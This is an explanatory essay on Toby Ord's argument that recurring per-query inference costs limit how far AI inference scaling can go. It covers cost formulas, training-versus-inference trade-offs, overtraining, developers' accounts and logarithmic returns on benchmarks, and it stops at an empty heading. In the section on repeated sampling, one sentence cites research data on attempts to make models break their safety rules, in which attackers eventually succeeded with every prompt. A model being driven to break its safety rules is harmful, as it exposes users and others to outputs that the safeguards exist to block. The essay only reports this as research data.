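# Recurring per-query costs as a limit on inference scaling

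## One-time training costs, recurring inference costs and the argument in outline

A company that offers a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, pays for computation once to train the model and again every time somebody uses it. Using a trained model is called inference. Since late 2024, the leading companies have raised performance partly by using more computation on each answer, which is called inference scaling.

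Toby Ord, a philosopher and senior researcher at Oxford University, argued in several papers in 2025 that inference scaling faces an economic limit that scaling up training does not. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but each additional user adds to the cost of inference. If Ord is right, the most capable systems will stay expensive for some time after they appear, and most people will have to wait to use them.

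### Training and inference

Training determines a language model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, divides the life of a model into pre-training, post-training and deployment. In pre-training, the model predicts each word in a vast body of text from the words before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. This produces a base model with wide knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, such as whether it follows instructions or refuses harmful requests.

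Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that matters most to Ord's argument. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, often in mathematics or programming, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Companies have used it to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. As Ord observed in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, reinforcement learning began as such a small part of the training budget that a company could multiply its spending on it by 10 or even 100 before the total doubled.

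Once training ends, the model's weights stay fixed and inference begins. The model produces its answer piece by piece, and each piece takes computation. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord compared pre-training to putting an employee through school and university, and inference to the time the employee then gets for a job. By default, a language model works like an employee with ten minutes to write a client's report. Inference scaling gives it a hundred minutes or a thousand, so it can draft, criticise and rearrange the report before handing it over. The employer pays for the schooling once, but pays for the working time on every report.

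### Tokens and their price

Providers charge for inference by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Output tokens, which the model generates, cost more than input tokens, which the user supplies. In late 2026, OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. Its competitor Anthropic also charges $8 and $40 for its own leading model, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version, according to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

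The price a provider charges for an answer has to cover the cost of computing it, and the provider also hopes to recover some of its training costs and make a profit. But the provider's cost and the user's bill both depend on the number of tokens, so an answer that takes thirty times as many tokens is roughly thirty times as expensive for each of them. The price per token can be misleading on its own because models differ in how much text they generate to finish a task, so OpenAI advises customers to compare the total cost of the task.

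### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to scale inference is to let the model reason for longer. Many providers offer a setting for this. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* lists levels from "none" to "xhigh". Depending on the problem, a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The user pays for these tokens at the output rate, although they do not appear in the answer.

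The guide's usage record for a single request shows 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens. Of the output tokens, 1,024 were reasoning and 162 were the visible answer. At the late-2026 price of GPT-6.2 Astra, this request would cost about 4.8 cents, against 0.7 cents for the same answer without the reasoning. With 30,000 tokens of reasoning, it would cost about $1.20. A user who sets the output limit too low can pay for the reasoning and get no answer, because the model may reach the limit before it starts to write one.

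Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question several times and keeping one answer, such as the most common or the one that does best on some test. The user pays for the discarded answers too. OpenAI bills every candidate, including those it never returns, so a request for the best of three can use up to three times the output-token limit for one answer.

The most expensive method uses teams of agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a programming environment. A lead agent can split a task among subagents, each of which reads and writes its own tokens. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. The number of subagents doesn't by itself determine how much the cost rises, since they may divide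 one large job or all work on the same small one. The total cost includes every agent's tokens and any charges for tools. OpenAI, for example, charges a cent per web search and bills the retrieved text as tokens at the model's usual rate.

A user can combine these methods, by asking for many attempts at high reasoning effort or giving each subagent a long time to think, and the costs then multiply.

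### Fixed, marginal and amortised cost

A fixed cost is one that a company pays once, however much its customers use the product. Training is a fixed cost. Marginal cost is what one further use adds, which here means the inference for one more query, a query being a single request to a model. If the company divides the fixed cost by the number of uses, it gets the amortised cost, the share of the training bill that each query has to carry. Together they make up the average cost of a query:

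average cost per query = F/Q + c

F is the training cost, Q is the number of queries the model answers before a newer one replaces it, and c is the inference cost of one query.

Training and inference costs affect the average cost per query differently as volume grows. Suppose training costs $1 billion, the model answers 100 billion queries, and inference costs one cent per query. The average cost is then two cents per query, half for training and half for inference. The table gives the average cost when the company multiplies either the training cost or the inference cost per query by ten, at this volume and at ten times this volume.

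| Spending (illustrative) | 100 billion queries | 1 trillion queries |
|---|---|---|
| Training $1 billion, inference $0.01 per query | $0.02 | $0.011 |
| Ten times the training cost | $0.11 | $0.02 |
| Ten times the inference cost | $0.11 | $0.101 |

At 100 billion queries, the two kinds of spending cost the company the same. At a trillion, the larger training run adds little to the average cost per query, while nearly all of the larger inference cost remains. More customers would bring the average in the middle row closer to one cent, but the average in the bottom row can never fall below ten cents.

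The two options cost the same when F equals cQ, meaning that the company spends as much on inference over the model's life as it did on training. Above that query volume, multiplying the training cost by some factor is cheaper than multiplying the inference cost by the same factor. According to Ord, the major companies were already passing this point in 2025, as they were starting to use more computation to serve models than to train them. The cheaper option may still be worse value, because ten times the training and ten times the inference may improve capability by different amounts.

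The formula also treats F and c as independent, but in practice a larger pre-training run usually goes with a model that has more weights and so needs more computation for every token. Ord conceded this in the 80,000 Hours interview. This dependence weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it. If the tenfold training run in the example also doubled the inference cost, the average at a trillion queries would be three cents, still less than a third of the figure for tenfold inference.

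### Ord's argument

Ord first set out the argument at length in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025). Ord notes that language models had until then been a business much like software, with a large up-front cost and a comparatively low cost for each additional customer. A company with such costs does well to set low prices and sign up as many people as possible. Revenue from the growing market could then pay for a training run far larger than the last.

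Inference scaling breaks this link because, as Ord explains, the recurring cost grows with time, the number of users and the amount each user asks for. A company therefore cannot recover it by keeping a model in service for longer, reaching a bigger market or relying on heavier use. Q is the product of these three quantities. A hundred million people who each make ten queries a day for a hundred days would produce the 100 billion queries in the example. Raising any of the three reduces the training cost per query but does not change c.

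The full argument has five premises:

1. Capability that comes from inference costs money in proportion to time, the number of users and the intensity of use. These costs therefore "can't be made up in volume".
2. Returns to inference are roughly logarithmic: performance rises by equal steps each time spending grows by the same factor. In Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, from November 2025, a typical pattern on reasoning tests is a rise from about 20% to about 80% for 100 times the computation.
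3. Recent gains rest largely on this kind of spending, and coming gains will too. Ord holds that reinforcement learning helped mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, and that reinforcement learning itself is close to the point where further large increases cost too much.
4. Computation gets cheaper, through better chips and more efficient software, but not fast enough to offset the growth in how much of it each query needs.
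5. Most users will not pay ten or a hundred times as much per query for an answer that took ten or a hundred times the computation.

The conclusion is that recurring costs limit how fast inference can scale. Let p be the most that a user will pay for a query, and k the cost of one unit of computation. A provider that wants to cover its costs can use at most p/k units on the query. If p stays constant, as premise 5 states, the computation per query can grow only as fast as k falls. Performance still improves, but by premise 2 a tenfold fall in k raises it by only one step.

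Frontier capability therefore reaches ordinary users late. Suppose, again for illustration, that computation becomes ten times cheaper every two years, and that a new ability needs 100 times the computation an ordinary user can afford. A laboratory with a hard problem and a large budget can use that ability at once, but the ordinary user has to wait four years for the price to fall far enough. Ord told 80,000 Hours that new abilities would enter society at the rate they get cheaper, rather than on the day a company finishes training a model and switches it on.

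The premises are not equally well supported. Premise 1 is almost a matter of accounting. Ord supports premises 2 and 3 with published test results, mostly from 2024 and 2025 models, but he describes premise 5 as a guess about what people will pay. The conclusion depends on all the premises. Recurring costs would not limit inference scaling if one-time spending could deliver the same gains, if costs fell quickly enough, or if users were willing to pay in proportion.

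In the Forethought essay, Ord limits premise 1 by distinguishing inference for customers from inference that a company runs during training, for instance to generate better training data. Spending on the second kind belongs to F. The sharpest challenge to premise 3 comes from *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which denies that most recent progress came from unsustainable spending per task. Redwood Research also doubts that premise 2 describes what happens when a model takes on longer tasks. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, mainly challenges premise 4. Epoch AI also considers the data on reinforcement learning behind premise 3 too thin for firm conclusions. In online discussion of Ord's papers, critics object to premise 5 because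 they expect willingness to pay to rise with the value of what the models can do.

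## How training and inference spending substitute for each other

Because inference costs recur with every query, a developer with many customers has a reason to build capability into the model during training rather than add it through inference. How much spending to shift to training depends on how many queries the model will answer and how much capability a dollar spent on each buys.

### Exchange rates

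Board games show how inference can substitute for training. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, has a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each available move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program could simply play the move the network rates highest, but it plays better if a search procedure calls the network thousands of times before each turn to explore moves and countermoves, as Ord describes in the Forethought essay. A developer who wants a stronger player can train the network further or let the search run longer.

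Ord draws an exchange rate from two earlier studies, Jones's work on board games from 2021 and an analysis that Villalobos and Atkinson published at Epoch AI in 2023. In Ord's summary, ten times the inference on a task often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pre-training. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this is between about three and ten times the pre-training. Ord condenses the range into a rule of thumb:

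effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

With an exponent of 0.7, ten times the inference counts as about five times the pre-training. Across the range of estimates behind that figure, a hundred times the inference could be worth anywhere from ten to a hundred times the pre-training. Both studies also came out before the first reasoning models, and reinforcement learning has since changed how well models use extra inference. The 0.7 is best treated as a plausible middle value.

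In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times as many. The number of queries determines which option costs less. Suppose an ordinary answer from the smaller model takes 10¹⁴ operations, roughly what a model with 100 billion weights needs to produce 500 tokens. With 10,000 times the inference, an answer takes 10¹⁸ operations, so a billion answers use as much computation as the entire larger training run. For a mathematician with a few hundred hard problems, the extra inference is clearly cheaper. But the hundred million users in the previous section's example make a billion queries a day, and if they all needed this level of performance, the larger training run would recover its cost in a day.

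### The cheapest mix

A developer doesn't have to choose one or the other. As before, let F be the training cost, c the inference cost of one query and Q the number of queries. Ord's rule amounts to a formula for capability:

capability = a·log F + b·log c

Here a is 1 and b is 0.7. The developer wants to reach a given capability at the lowest total cost, F + cQ. At the cheapest mix, one more dollar must add as much capability in training as it would in inference, since otherwise the developer could save money by moving a dollar from one to the other. A dollar of training adds a/F. A dollar of inference has to be shared among Q queries, so it raises c by only 1/Q and adds b/(cQ). Setting the two equal gives

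F / (cQ) = a / b

The developer should therefore spend about 59% of the total on training and 41% on inference, a ratio of 1 to 0.7.

These shares stay the same however many queries the model answers, but the amounts change. If the number of queries rises a hundredfold and capability stays the same, the cheapest mix has 6.7 times the training spending and one fifteenth of the inference spending per query, so the total bill rises by a factor of 6.7. Serving the extra queries with the old model would raise the bill by a factor of about 42.

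The table repeats the calculation for the ends of Ord's range.

| Pre-training equivalent of ten times the inference | Training share | Inference share | Training after a hundredfold rise in queries | Inference per query after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude | 67% | 33% | 4.6 times | 1/22 |
| 0.7 orders of magnitude | 59% | 41% | 6.7 times | 1/15 |
| 1 order of magnitude | 50% | 50% | 10 times | 1/10 |

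Premise 1 still holds after this calculation, but it limits a large company less than it first appears to, because a large customer base can pay for training that makes some of the inference unnecessary.

By the same formula, a developer can avoid rising recurring costs for as long as use grows as fast as its training budget. If the number of queries grows tenfold, the developer can gain one effective order of magnitude with ten times the training, without changing inference per query or the average cost per query. Once use grows more slowly than the training budget, the cheapest way to gain more capability includes more inference on every query. If the number of queries stays fixed, for example, the cheapest way to get the same gain is to multiply both training and inference per query by about 3.9, which makes each query cost almost four times as much.

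### Limits of the formula

Ord points out that inference spending helps far more on some tasks than on others, which the formula doesn't account for. It helps most on tasks that take people a long time and on those where a computer or a person can check the solution objectively, as in much of mathematics and programming. A user can also vary the spending by task, using perhaps 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on everything else. A developer can't target pre-training this way, because a larger model costs more to run on easy questions too.

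Using the extra capability selectively favours spending on inference. If only one query in a hundred needs it, the relevant Q is a hundredth of the total. The calculation above then applies in reverse, so the cheapest mix has fifteen times the inference on each of those queries and about one seventh of the training. This somewhat understates the value of training, since a better model may also help a little with the other ninety-nine queries.

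The logarithmic formula also omits limits on how far training and inference can replace each other. Ord notes that many methods of using more inference plateau, after which extra computation adds nothing until researchers find a better method. A model of the GPT-4 generation could not have made good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. Training can also reach limits. Ord wrote the essay after unnamed employees of leading laboratories had told reporters that pre-training well beyond the size of GPT-4 brought only modest gains, possibly because good data was scarce. A developer in that position may have to buy more inference even where the formula favors training.

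A developer pays for training months before it knows how many people will use the model, but pays for inference only as they use it. If Q turns out to be a tenth of the forecast, the company can buy less inference, but it can't recover what it spent on extra training. This uncertainty is a reason to train less than the formula suggests, especially for a company without an established market. Competition may be a reason to train more, because a rival with a better model can take customers included in the forecast.

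The formula also assumes that one party sets both training and inference spending. In practice, the developer chooses the training budget, while the customer often chooses how long the model reasons and pays for the tokens. A customer who wants one difficult answer can't commission a larger training run, so they can only spend more on inference, even when the training would cost less across many customers.

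### Larger models cost more to run

The formula's largest omission is the link, which Ord conceded, between a larger training run and a higher inference cost. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard estimates that training a model with N parameters (weights) on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations, and that running it takes about 2N operations per token. Doubling the parameters therefore roughly doubles the cost of running the model for as long as anybody uses it.

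How much larger a model becomes when its training budget grows depends on how the developer divides the budget between parameters and text. The usual guide is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and named after a model with 70 billion parameters. The law describes a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. As the training budget grows, loss is lowest when N and D increase at about the same rate, which in practice means about 20 training tokens per parameter. Since training cost is proportional to the product of N and D, each grows with the square root of the budget. A budget ten times as large therefore gives a model about 3.2 times as large, which costs about 3.2 times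 as much per token to run.

This changes the cheapest mix. Suppose Ord's 0.7 measures the value of extra tokens from a model of fixed size. If the developer multiplies F by ten and keeps c constant, each query gets only about a third as many tokens, because each token costs 3.2 times as much. The lost tokens subtract 0.35 effective orders of magnitude (half of 0.7), so ten times the training adds 0.65 instead of 1. The cheapest mix becomes 48% training and 52% inference. A hundredfold rise in queries then requires about eleven times the training, and the inference cost of each query falls to one ninth instead of one fifteenth.

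A developer that follows the Chinchilla rule still saves money by training more as query volume grows, but it saves less than it could because the rule ignores the cost of using the model.

### Training smaller models for longer

A developer can weaken the link between training and running costs by training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This practice, called overtraining, raises the one-time cost of training but lowers the cost of every token the model processes afterwards.

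In 2023, Sardana and colleagues extended the Chinchilla law by counting the inference a model will do over its life as part of its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a 70-billion-parameter model is trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is 20 per parameter, and that both exponents in the law are 0.3. At the Chinchilla optimum, the loss terms for model size and training text are then equal. Halving the model raises the size term by 23%, so the text term has to fall by 23% to restore the original loss, which takes 2.4 times as much text. Training costs 20% more, because the model is half as large but processes 2.4 times as many tokens, while each token it handles in use costs half as much.

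| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training cost | Inference cost per token | Cheaper overall than the 70-billion model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 35 billion | 3.4 trillion | 96 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 trillion tokens in use |
| 17.5 billion | 15.7 trillion | about 900 | 2.8 | 0.25 | 10 trillion tokens in use |

The last column is the break-even volume, the number of tokens at which the savings in use have repaid the extra training:

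break-even volume = extra training operations / operations saved per token

The 35-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 × 10²³ extra operations to train and saves 70 billion operations per token, so the savings equal the extra training after about 1.7 trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per query, a service with a billion queries a day would reach that point within two days. The smallest model starts to use less total compute than the middle one at about 27 trillion tokens, or after 27 days. A widely used model will easily pass both points, while a model that a research group trains for its own experiments may never reach the first.

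Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, use the same kind of loss, with separate terms for size and data, to find both the best training allocation and the crossovers that arise in deployment. By their formula, halving the part of the loss that depends on a resource takes 2^(1/α) times as much of that resource, or about ten times as much when α is 0.3.

That result sets a minimum model size for the example above. Unlimited text would at best remove the text term from the loss. The size term could then double without raising the loss, so the model could shrink by a factor of ten but no further. As the model approaches that size, the amount of text it needs rises without limit. In the table, the second halving already costs far more than the first. Overtraining can therefore cut the recurring cost of a given capability several times over, but it can't cancel a hundredfold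 increase in tokens per query.

Sardana and colleagues assumed that the model makes one attempt at each query. Roberts and colleagues considered models that make several, and measured the chance that at least one attempt is correct. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A small model costs less per attempt, so it can make more attempts for the same money. The paper's main comparison allows 140 billion operations, enough for one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model or 70 passes through a one-billion-parameter model.

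To find the best model for such a budget, Roberts and colleagues fitted their equations to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, once to predict a form of loss and once to predict accuracy directly. In both versions, the best models were much smaller and much more heavily trained than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and the difference was greater in the accuracy version. The researchers then trained models in the recommended region from scratch. These outperformed Chinchilla-style models over a range of fixed inference budgets on eight tasks, including simple knowledge questions and multi-step arithmetic. The advantage persisted after fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples of the desired behaviour, although overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

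The experiments give good evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its size at the frontier. The largest model had fewer than a billion parameters, but the forecasts extend to training runs of 10²⁵ operations, far larger than any in the experiments. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct. This suits a programming task with an automatic test, but for an essay or a business decision somebody has to pick out the good answer, which adds to the cost.

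Roberts and colleagues also set the training and inference budgets separately and then look for the best model within both. Their result is about what to train once a company has set those budgets, whereas the 59:41 calculation is about how to set them. Together, they imply that a company expecting heavy use should spend more on training and use much of the extra money to keep the model small.

### Developers' accounts

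Company accounts give a rough check on these calculations. Epoch AI estimated how much three developers spent on computation, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the Chinese companies Minimax and Z.ai.

| Company and period | Revenue | Computation for research and development | Computation for inference | Research and development share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
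| Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference spending from its gross margin. The Information, a technology news site, had reported a margin of 40%, so Epoch AI assumed that the other 60% of revenue went to inference. Epoch AI therefore calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

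Anthropic's 60% is very close to the 59% implied by Ord's exchange rate, but this is probably a coincidence. Research and development includes experiments and unreleased models, and much of what a fast-growing company trains in one year earns its revenue in the next. A proper test would compare the whole cost of developing a model with the cost of running it over its life.

The other two companies appear to fit the formula badly, since it predicts the same split at any volume. They may have trained for customers they did not yet have. Z.ai's figures would match the 59:41 split if it had planned for about fourteen times the inference it sold in that half-year. The formula also leaves out the minimum amount of training that a newcomer may need to offer a competitive model.

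Ord remarked that the major companies were starting to use more computation for serving models than for training them. This does not fit Anthropic's accounts for 2025 if all research and development counts as training. It could still be true if training means only the final run for each released model, which is just part of research and development.

More recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that computation was the company's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion. That expense covers both training and inference.

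The filing's figures for 2025 allow a check on Epoch AI's total. *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, puts spending on computation and infrastructure at $4.4 billion for the first nine months. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports last-quarter sales of a little under 70 cents per dollar of such spending, which implies about $3 billion more in spending. The sum of roughly $7.4 billion is close to Epoch AI's $6.8 billion, but it doesn't show how the money was divided.

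The 2026 totals give an upper bound on the cost of inference, even though they don't separate it from training. If Anthropic had spent nothing on training in the second quarter, inference would have cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 60 cents for 2025. Recurring costs therefore took a smaller share of revenue than the year before, even as customers gave the models much longer tasks. This is some evidence that per-query costs don't tightly limit inference scaling, at least for this company's customers. It does not show that the cost of a query fell, because the share also drops when customers are willing to pay more.

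Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit to a loss. Anthropic attributed this mainly to a $2.0 billion charge for matching charitable donations and to $5.0 billion of computation under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. By Sacra's figures, computation and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in total, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

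The c in the formula therefore varies in the short run. When demand outgrows the capacity a company has reserved, an additional query can cost more than the average one. The short-term contracts may have covered training as well as customer queries, so the filing's $5.0 billion doesn't measure the effect on inference alone.

Long-term contracts have the opposite effect. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure agreements in the October filing and reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. The company must pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it, so an extra query on an idle chip adds little to what it already owes. If the chips are busy, the query displaces other work, such as serving another customer or training the next model. Over the years in which a company decides how much capacity to reserve, though, inference is a recurring cost in the sense premise 1 requires,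 because more use means signing for more chips.

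## What logarithmic returns imply for the growth of cost

According to premise 2 of Ord's argument, returns to inference are roughly logarithmic, so a provider has to keep multiplying its spending per query to improve performance at a steady rate. The multiplier depends on the task. On some tests, gaining ten points of accuracy roughly doubles the cost, while on others no realistic budget would be enough. Measurements from 2026 broadly support the premise for scores on a fixed test, but the premise describes the cost of longer tasks less well.

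### Reading a chart with a logarithmic axis

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a chart plotting the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, against the computation used per answer. The computation axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied the computation by the same factor. Accuracy seemed to climb in a straight line on this chart, but on an ordinary axis it would rise quickly and then flatten.

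Ord's essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) contrasts the o1 chart with the chart of Moore's law, which has a logarithmic vertical axis. A straight line on the Moore's law chart means that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially. On the o1 chart, where the horizontal axis is logarithmic, it means that computation has to grow exponentially to keep accuracy rising at a constant rate. OpenAI put no numbers on the horizontal axis, so readers could not work out how fast computation has to grow.

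A straight line on such a chart has the formula

score = s + b·log₁₀(C)

In the pattern Ord calls typical, 100 times the computation raises a score from 20% to 80%. With logarithmic returns, that is a gain of 30 points for each tenfold increase in computation. Gaining 10 more points then multiplies the cost per answer by 10^(10/30), or about 2.15.

The table applies this to a model that scores 20% at one cent per answer. The last column shows the extra cost of each step divided by the increase in the share of correct answers.

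| Score | Cost per answer | Cost of each additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.01 | – |
| 30% | $0.022 | $0.12 |
| 40% | $0.046 | $0.25 |
| 50% | $0.10 | $0.54 |
| 60% | $0.22 | $1.15 |
| 70% | $0.46 | $2.49 |
| 80% | $1.00 | $5.36 |

The step from 70% to 80% accuracy costs more than the previous five steps combined. At 80%, the average correct answer costs $1.25, but each correct answer gained in the last step costs $5.36. A user who looks only at the average will underestimate the cost of further accuracy.

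The multiplier is very sensitive to b. A ten-point gain multiplies the cost by 10 if each tenfold increase adds ten points, but by 100 if each adds only five.

If computation becomes ten times cheaper every two years, as in the earlier illustration, and b is 30, a user whose spending stays constant would gain 15 points a year. To gain 30 points a year, the user would have to spend 3.2 times as much each year as the year before.

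### Why more attempts bring logarithmic gains

Repeated sampling is the easiest method to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 458 attempts give 99%. Returns on a single hard problem are quite good, because raising that chance from 20% to 80% takes about seven times as many attempts.

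The problems in a test vary widely in difficulty, so the average score rises more slowly. Suppose a test has five equal groups of problems, which the model solves on 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of attempts, respectively.

| Attempts per problem | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 93% |

In the middle of the range, each tenfold increase makes one more group of problems solvable and adds about 20 points. The straight line comes from the spread of difficulty across the test, since no individual problem follows it.

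Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured such curves in *Large Language Monkeys*, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, often grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. The DeepSeek model gained about 17 points for each tenfold increase in attempts, so each further ten points would take about four times as many attempts.

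Ord pointed out that this brute-force method produces much the same straight stretch as OpenAI's chart for o1. The line's shape alone therefore can't show whether a model reasons more efficiently than one that just retries repeatedly. Ord guessed that o1 was more efficient, but found little evidence of this in the published data.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues worked out which mixtures of problems produce slow average gains in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). Using Brown's data on 128 mathematics problems, they confirmed that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. The average failure rate falls more slowly, as a power law k^(−g) for some constant g, if enough problems have a success chance close to zero. They proved that this heavy tail of very hard problems is sufficient for a power law and, under mild conditions,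 necessary. In a second data set, on attempts to make models break their safety rules, one model had no such tail because the attackers eventually succeeded with every prompt, and its curve rose faster than any power law.

The power law is more realistic at high scores than the logarithmic formula, which eventually predicts scores above 100%. If g is 0.3, halving the remaining failures takes about ten times as many attempts, as with the training loss in the previous section.

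Longer reasoning is harder to analyse because each step depends on the ones before it. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) modelled such reasoning as a random path through a network of skills and also found that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of computation. This shows that the pattern doesn't require independent attempts, although a simplified model can't establish the value of b for a real system.

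### Where the line bends

No score can exceed 100%, so every straight stretch ends. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Seed research group at the Chinese company ByteDance, gives unusually detailed measurements of the whole curve. Five models worked for 12 hours at a time on 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and formal mathematics. Their average scores followed an S-curve in the logarithm of time:

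score = ceiling / (1 + (t_mid/t)^r)

Here t is the time spent, t_mid is the time at which the model reaches half its ceiling, and r sets how steeply the curve rises. This fit's typical error was 0.39 points, against 0.72 for a straight line. The S-curve has one more adjustable parameter, which explains some of its better fit, but it also predicted the second half of the 12-hour runs to within a point. Time is only a rough substitute for spending, because a model may use more tokens in one hour than in the next.

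The last few points are much more expensive on the S-curve than on the straight line. If r is 0.6, rising from 20% to 80% of the ceiling takes about 100 times as long, which matches Ord's typical pattern. Rising from 80% to 90% then takes 3.9 times as long, compared with 2.15 times on the straight line, and rising from 90% to 99% takes 54 times as long.

Easy questions reach this region first. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports the gains from using 15 to 20 times as much computation on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on easy questions, where it was already 94.4%, by 8.5 points on medium questions, and by 9.0 points on hard questions, where it roughly doubled.

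A curve can also flatten far below 100%. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, the older Pythia models solved none of the problems on one programming test, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. More spending is useless when p is zero or close to it.

The best recent evidence on plateaus comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far larger token budgets than most published tests allow. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of the usual range to the new limit, and the equivalent gain in points per tenfold increase in budget.

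| Test | Increase in tokens per attempt | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
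| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At these rates, gaining ten more points would multiply the cost by about seven on FrontierMath and about forty on Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, a ten-point gain is out of reach. TerminalBench looks flat in the third column only because the budget rose by little more than a third. All these slopes are much lower than Ord's 30, partly because they are measured from the point where ordinary tests stop, after the easiest gains. They are also imprecise, especially for FrontierMath, where the sample had only 12 problems and the gain was 11.7 ± 11 points.

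A plateau may result from how a model spends its tokens, in which case a different method can restore the gains. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 open-ended problems with no known best solution, such as making a program run as fast as possible. It rated solutions with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because a contestant who makes ten times as many attempts as another is ten times as likely to produce the best one.

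Four coding agents worked on each problem with up to 100 million tokens. At first, several improved faster than independent attempts would, because they built on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four had fallen below the 400-point rate on average across the problems. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions produced a solution rated 264 points above the result of one long session and 355 above that of ten short ones. The strongest human programmers in past contests improved at an increasing rate for days and overtook the agents.

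*EdgeBench* found that continuous work beat independent restarts, which fits the early part of these curves. McFadyen and colleagues also found that splitting a budget among ten attempts added only three points on FrontierMath, but 19 on Humanity's Last Exam. A user can therefore postpone the plateau by restarting at the right moment, but this only restores the logarithmic rate of improvement.

### Checking the answers

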